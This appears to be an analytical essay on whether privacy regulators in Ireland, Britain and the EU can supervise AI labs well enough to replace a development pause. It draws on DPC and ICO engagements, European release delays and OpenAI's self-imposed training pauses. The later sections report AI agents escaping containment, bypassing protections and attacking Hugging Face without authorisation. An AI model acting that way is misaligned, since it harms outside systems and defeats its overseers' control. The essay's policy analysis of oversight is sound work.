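Ireland's supervisors dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services over five years, according to a summary from the Data Protection Commission (2026). The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Some products were language models or agents, but others were tools for checking ages, recognising faces or recommending what to watch, which have little to do with frontier AI.

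Generative AI accounted for about a fifth of the Irish Data Protection Commission's dealings with companies, based on figures that Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, gave in May. He said AI made up 25% of those dealings and generative AI made up 79% of the AI share, as Linkomies reported in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

In these voluntary talks before launch, a company shows the supervisors its plans, risk assessments and safeguards, and they respond with recommendations. Most of the AI cases ended this way. The Data Protection Commission keeps these talks separate from its formal inquiries and calls them a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". It rarely stops a company, though it did stop Meta and X.

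Supervisors raised transparency most often, in 72% of their decisions, according to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026). Most of these decisions were probably recommendations rather than formal rulings. Some companies had deliberately not disclosed their fraud-detection systems, because fraudsters can evade a system more easily once they know about it. The DPC replied that a company must inform people before it uses their data, and that explaining later does not make up for failing to do so. The other main problem was how companies used legitimate interests to justify training.

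The authority says it secured "significant improvements" in companies' legal grounds, their transparency, the amount of data they use and their protection of children. Its best example came later, with the December 2026 agreement not to train on private messages. An agent connected to someone's inbox can also read messages from other people, who probably do not know the agent exists. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), several companies also committed not to train on sensitive data, such as health data. Supervisors changed these companies' plans without a court case.

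The five-year report is weaker evidence than that episode because the authority's unit that supervised the technology multinationals also gathered the findings, so officials were judging how well their own advice had worked. They measured improvement against what each company first proposed. A company that expects objections can propose more than it needs and then give some of it up, which would look like a success for the supervisors.

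It is also hard to know what would have happened without the authority's recommendations. Some companies would have improved their privacy notices anyway on their own lawyers' advice, and companies that volunteer their plans may be more willing to listen than others. An independent reviewer could check a sample of recommendations to see whether each company had followed them a year later. The authority might struggle to staff such checks itself. It received 16,160 complaints in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, according to William Fry's *A Record-Breaking Year*.

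### What ten developers promised in Britain

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handled personal data or committed to doing so. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. DeepSeek's inclusion is surprising because it told Italy's regulator in 2025 that European law did not apply to it.

The ICO had started with 11 companies, as Stan reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026). The ICO chose them in 2025 based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data, but not on how capable their models were. It suspended its supervision of the eleventh company, Musk's xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into Grok. That investigation was still under way in October.

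The ten companies' changes fall under three headings:

- clearer information about how they use people's data
- stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, such as objecting to training
- tougher assessments of the companies' own safeguards

The ICO says it is monitoring progress and will intervene if companies expose people to avoidable harm (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). Anyone can check the first two kinds of change by reading the new notice or sending a request, but the third happens inside the company, so the public depends on the ICO to check it.

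Some people don't trust the ICO to follow up. In June, critics accused it of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). But handling individual complaints is different from supervising ten large companies, and the ICO may have neglected the complaints to concentrate on the companies. It has also secured more than promises. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO credited its work with changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and with stopping data processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations.

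The ICO also acknowledged that the way developers now train these models makes it technically difficult to comply with UK data-protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). These difficulties suggest that developers may be unable to comply in some cases, although ICO official Stephen Almond had told them in 2023 that there was no excuse for getting privacy wrong.

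Sensitive data is the clearest example. A developer that collects text from all over the web will probably pick up details of people's health or religion, and no GDPR exception for using such data neatly fits training a general model. Alex Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, calls this "a known problem without a solution" in *Mind the gap*. A strict regulator could tell developers to stop training until they have a solution, which would amount to a development pause on privacy grounds. The ICO instead accepted gradual improvements from companies whose training may still not fully comply. This is probably more practical, but it makes "existing law already applies" a less reassuring answer to people who want a pause.

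### What late releases in Europe show

Critics say European regulators already slow AI down too much. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, July 2026) reported that, in a "Governance AI" study of advanced language models, 11% of releases reached Europe later than the United States or not at all.

The size of this effect depends on how long the delays were. If the late models arrived three months behind on average and companies blocked none of them, the average delay across all releases would be

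$$0.11 \times 90 \approx 10 \text{ days}$$

A few models that never arrive could matter more than that. A simple count also gives a minor update the same weight as a company's best new model.

A company may hold back a product in Europe because of data-protection law, another European law, a shortage of staff or poor performance in some languages. When Apple withheld AI features from the EU in 2024, it blamed the EU's law on large digital platforms. These causes are hard to separate by comparing Europe only with the United States. Adding Britain would help, because it has similar privacy rules to the EU but not the same law on platforms.

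Even if privacy law caused every delay, a late release would not mean slower development. If a lab finishes a new model every six months and releases each one in Europe three months after the United States, its pace of development is unchanged. Meta, for instance, was training Llama 4 in 2024 while it was holding back releases in Europe.

Delays could slow development indirectly by leaving companies with less money for training, but the effect would probably be small. Suppose a company makes a quarter of its sales in Europe, sells each model for a year, and loses three months of European sales on 11% of its models. It would lose

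$$0.11 \times \frac{3}{12} \times 0.25 \approx 0.7\%$$

of its revenue. Even this is too high, because most customers would keep paying for the older model in the meantime.

Both sides can still use the 11% figure. Opponents of regulation can say that Europeans went without tools that Americans had. Privacy regulators can answer that some companies were late because they were fixing a real problem, and that most releases were not late. Supporters of a pause might add that AI companies can survive a delay, though the figure is weak evidence about whether they could afford to stop training, because they were selling the same models elsewhere while they waited.

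### When OpenAI stopped itself

OpenAI has interrupted its own work for longer than any regulator is known to have interrupted frontier training. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, probably in response to that summer's attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules.

OpenAI stopped more work in the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, than in the first. It did so because a research model had gained limited internet access, which sounds less serious than an attack on another company.

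If the August pause began on the day of the announcement, it ended around 1 September, and OpenAI had to stop again less than three weeks later. Whatever OpenAI changed in August did not prevent another containment failure. To its credit, the company noticed the second failure and acted on it.

By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had removed live internet access from frontier training and had its strongest models continually testing the containment. Staff had to write a safety case, an argument with evidence that a model is safe enough. The company also reviewed models before moving them from research to staff use and again before release. Some of these changes may have come after work resumed.

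OpenAI can also stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but the time it takes to detect an escape matters much more than this. If staff take six hours to notice that an agent has escaped, the agent can keep acting for those six hours before anyone gives the order.

No regulator appears to have ordered either pause or set the conditions for ending it. The ICO disclosed its enquiries about agents a week after work resumed, and the FTC sent its demands for documents on 14 October. Regulators may have influenced the pauses indirectly, since the Commission could enforce the AI Act against these companies from 2 August, 16 days before the first pause. But OpenAI itself decided when the danger was great enough to stop work and when it was safe to resume.

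A company can stop development much faster than a regulator could order it to, because it sees the problem first and needs no legal procedure. However, it also has the most to lose from stopping, so a lab that is short of money or has a close rival might keep going.

Outside testing also depends on the companies' cooperation, at least in Britain. In September, White reported that Anthropic might withhold its model Claude Mythos 5.1. The AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, could not have insisted on testing it. A year earlier, Hersey (2025) noted in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rulebook obliged developers to share their models for evaluation. The European Commission has since gained the power to demand access, but Britain's institute has not.

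A company may have good reasons to keep a dangerous model away from outsiders, since every additional copy could be stolen. But a public body that tests only the models companies choose to submit may miss the ones that most need testing. Anthropic's position was also awkward because it had just promised outside evaluators almost the same access as its own staff, and under both arrangements Anthropic chooses who gets access.

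### Whether supervision reaches loss of control

Most people who want a pause worry about losing control of AI, meaning that a system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop it. The supervisors' record contains little about this risk. In the Irish report, the authority's observations on AI cover transparency, legal grounds, the right to object, the amount of data, children and automated decisions. Jameson lists five topics in the ICO's expectations: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and sensitive data. Neither list includes containment.

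The regulators were doing their jobs, since the law makes them responsible for personal data. Their success with data does not show that supervising companies would work against a different danger.

The ICO has come closest to supervising companies for loss of control. It questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents, some of which had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also asked for evidence by 20 November on how organisations manage the risks of agents, and will use the answers in guidance and a statutory code of practice.

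Nevinson's principle establishes who is responsible after something goes wrong, but not how engineers can prevent it. The same is true of the statement in the ICO's *Innovation opportunities* that agents "must never take actions that break the law". Everyone in the debate wants agents to obey the law, but people who want a pause doubt that developers know how to ensure this.

According to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO noted in January 2026 that organisations could, for the foreseeable future, control which actions an agent is authorised to take and which information it can reach. The ICO's thinking about agents depended on this assumption, which now looks shaky. Organisations can decide what to authorise, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. A regulator who checks an agent's permissions learns what the company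 wanted it to do, but an escaped agent is dangerous because it does things the company did not intend.

Data protection does little to make an escape less likely, but it can reduce the harm. The ICO has warned that people can sometimes extract training data from models, and that the data may include passwords and API keys, the codes that let one program use another. If a developer removes these from its training data, an escaped agent has fewer ways into other people's systems. An agent is also less dangerous if it cannot read anyone's email.

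Supervision of agents already on sale is still voluntary in Britain. On 2 December, the ICO said OpenAI had agreed to a monitoring scheme for "dots", assistants inside ChatGPT that can act before a user asks (KBY Technologies, *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*). The ICO had used almost the same words about Meta's agent, Muse, a week earlier. These schemes might reveal misbehaviour in ordinary use, but the most serious known escapes happened during testing, before the agents went on sale.

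The European Commission's AI Office is better placed because its remit under the AI Act includes these risks. Its supervision may show that a pause is unnecessary. As of early December 2026, though, its only known action was to question the companies about the escapes after they happened.

Supervising one company at a time also creates a competitive problem, because a lab that slows down alone could fall behind its rivals. If an official asks a lab to spend another three months on containment, the lab has a reason to resist the advice or follow it as quickly as possible. Privacy rules create less of this problem because a company can often comply by changing a notice or leaving out some data. Supervisors could avoid the problem by demanding the same containment from every frontier lab at once, but this would amount to a pause if the labs needed months to comply.

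### How to find out

The most direct evidence for supervision would be a case in which officials made a lab safer before anything went wrong. For example, a regulator might read a test plan, notice that the agent could reach the internet, and get the company to close the connection. The regulator's letters and the revised plan would prove that it had prompted the change. The Irish authority already has a similar example involving private messages, but no regulator seems to have published one about containing an AI agent.

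An independent body could also test the supervisors by giving them 20 plans for AI experiments, after hiding a known weakness in five of them, and counting how many weaknesses the supervisors find. Airports check their security staff this way, by sending people through with fake weapons. If the supervisors missed most of the weaknesses, their approval of a real experiment would be weak evidence that its plan was sound.

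Counting escapes would help, provided companies had to report them all, but it would take a lot of tests. Suppose each test has a probability $p$ of an escape. The chance of seeing no escapes in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, that chance must be no more than 0.05, which requires approximately

$$n = \frac{3}{p}$$

tests without a single escape. To show that fewer than one test in 10,000 leads to an escape, supervised labs would need about 30,000 clean tests. The result would apply only to models like the ones they tested, and by the time they finished they would probably have stronger ones.

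How long repairs take may be the most useful thing to measure. OpenAI resumed work 11 days after its second halt. If labs can usually fix a containment failure in a week or two, and the repairs hold, brief stops at individual companies may be enough, and a supervisor could order or check those stops. If repairs usually take longer than building the next model, each lab will be running a stronger model before it has secured the last one. More advice from supervisors would not solve that, and the labs would have to slow down.
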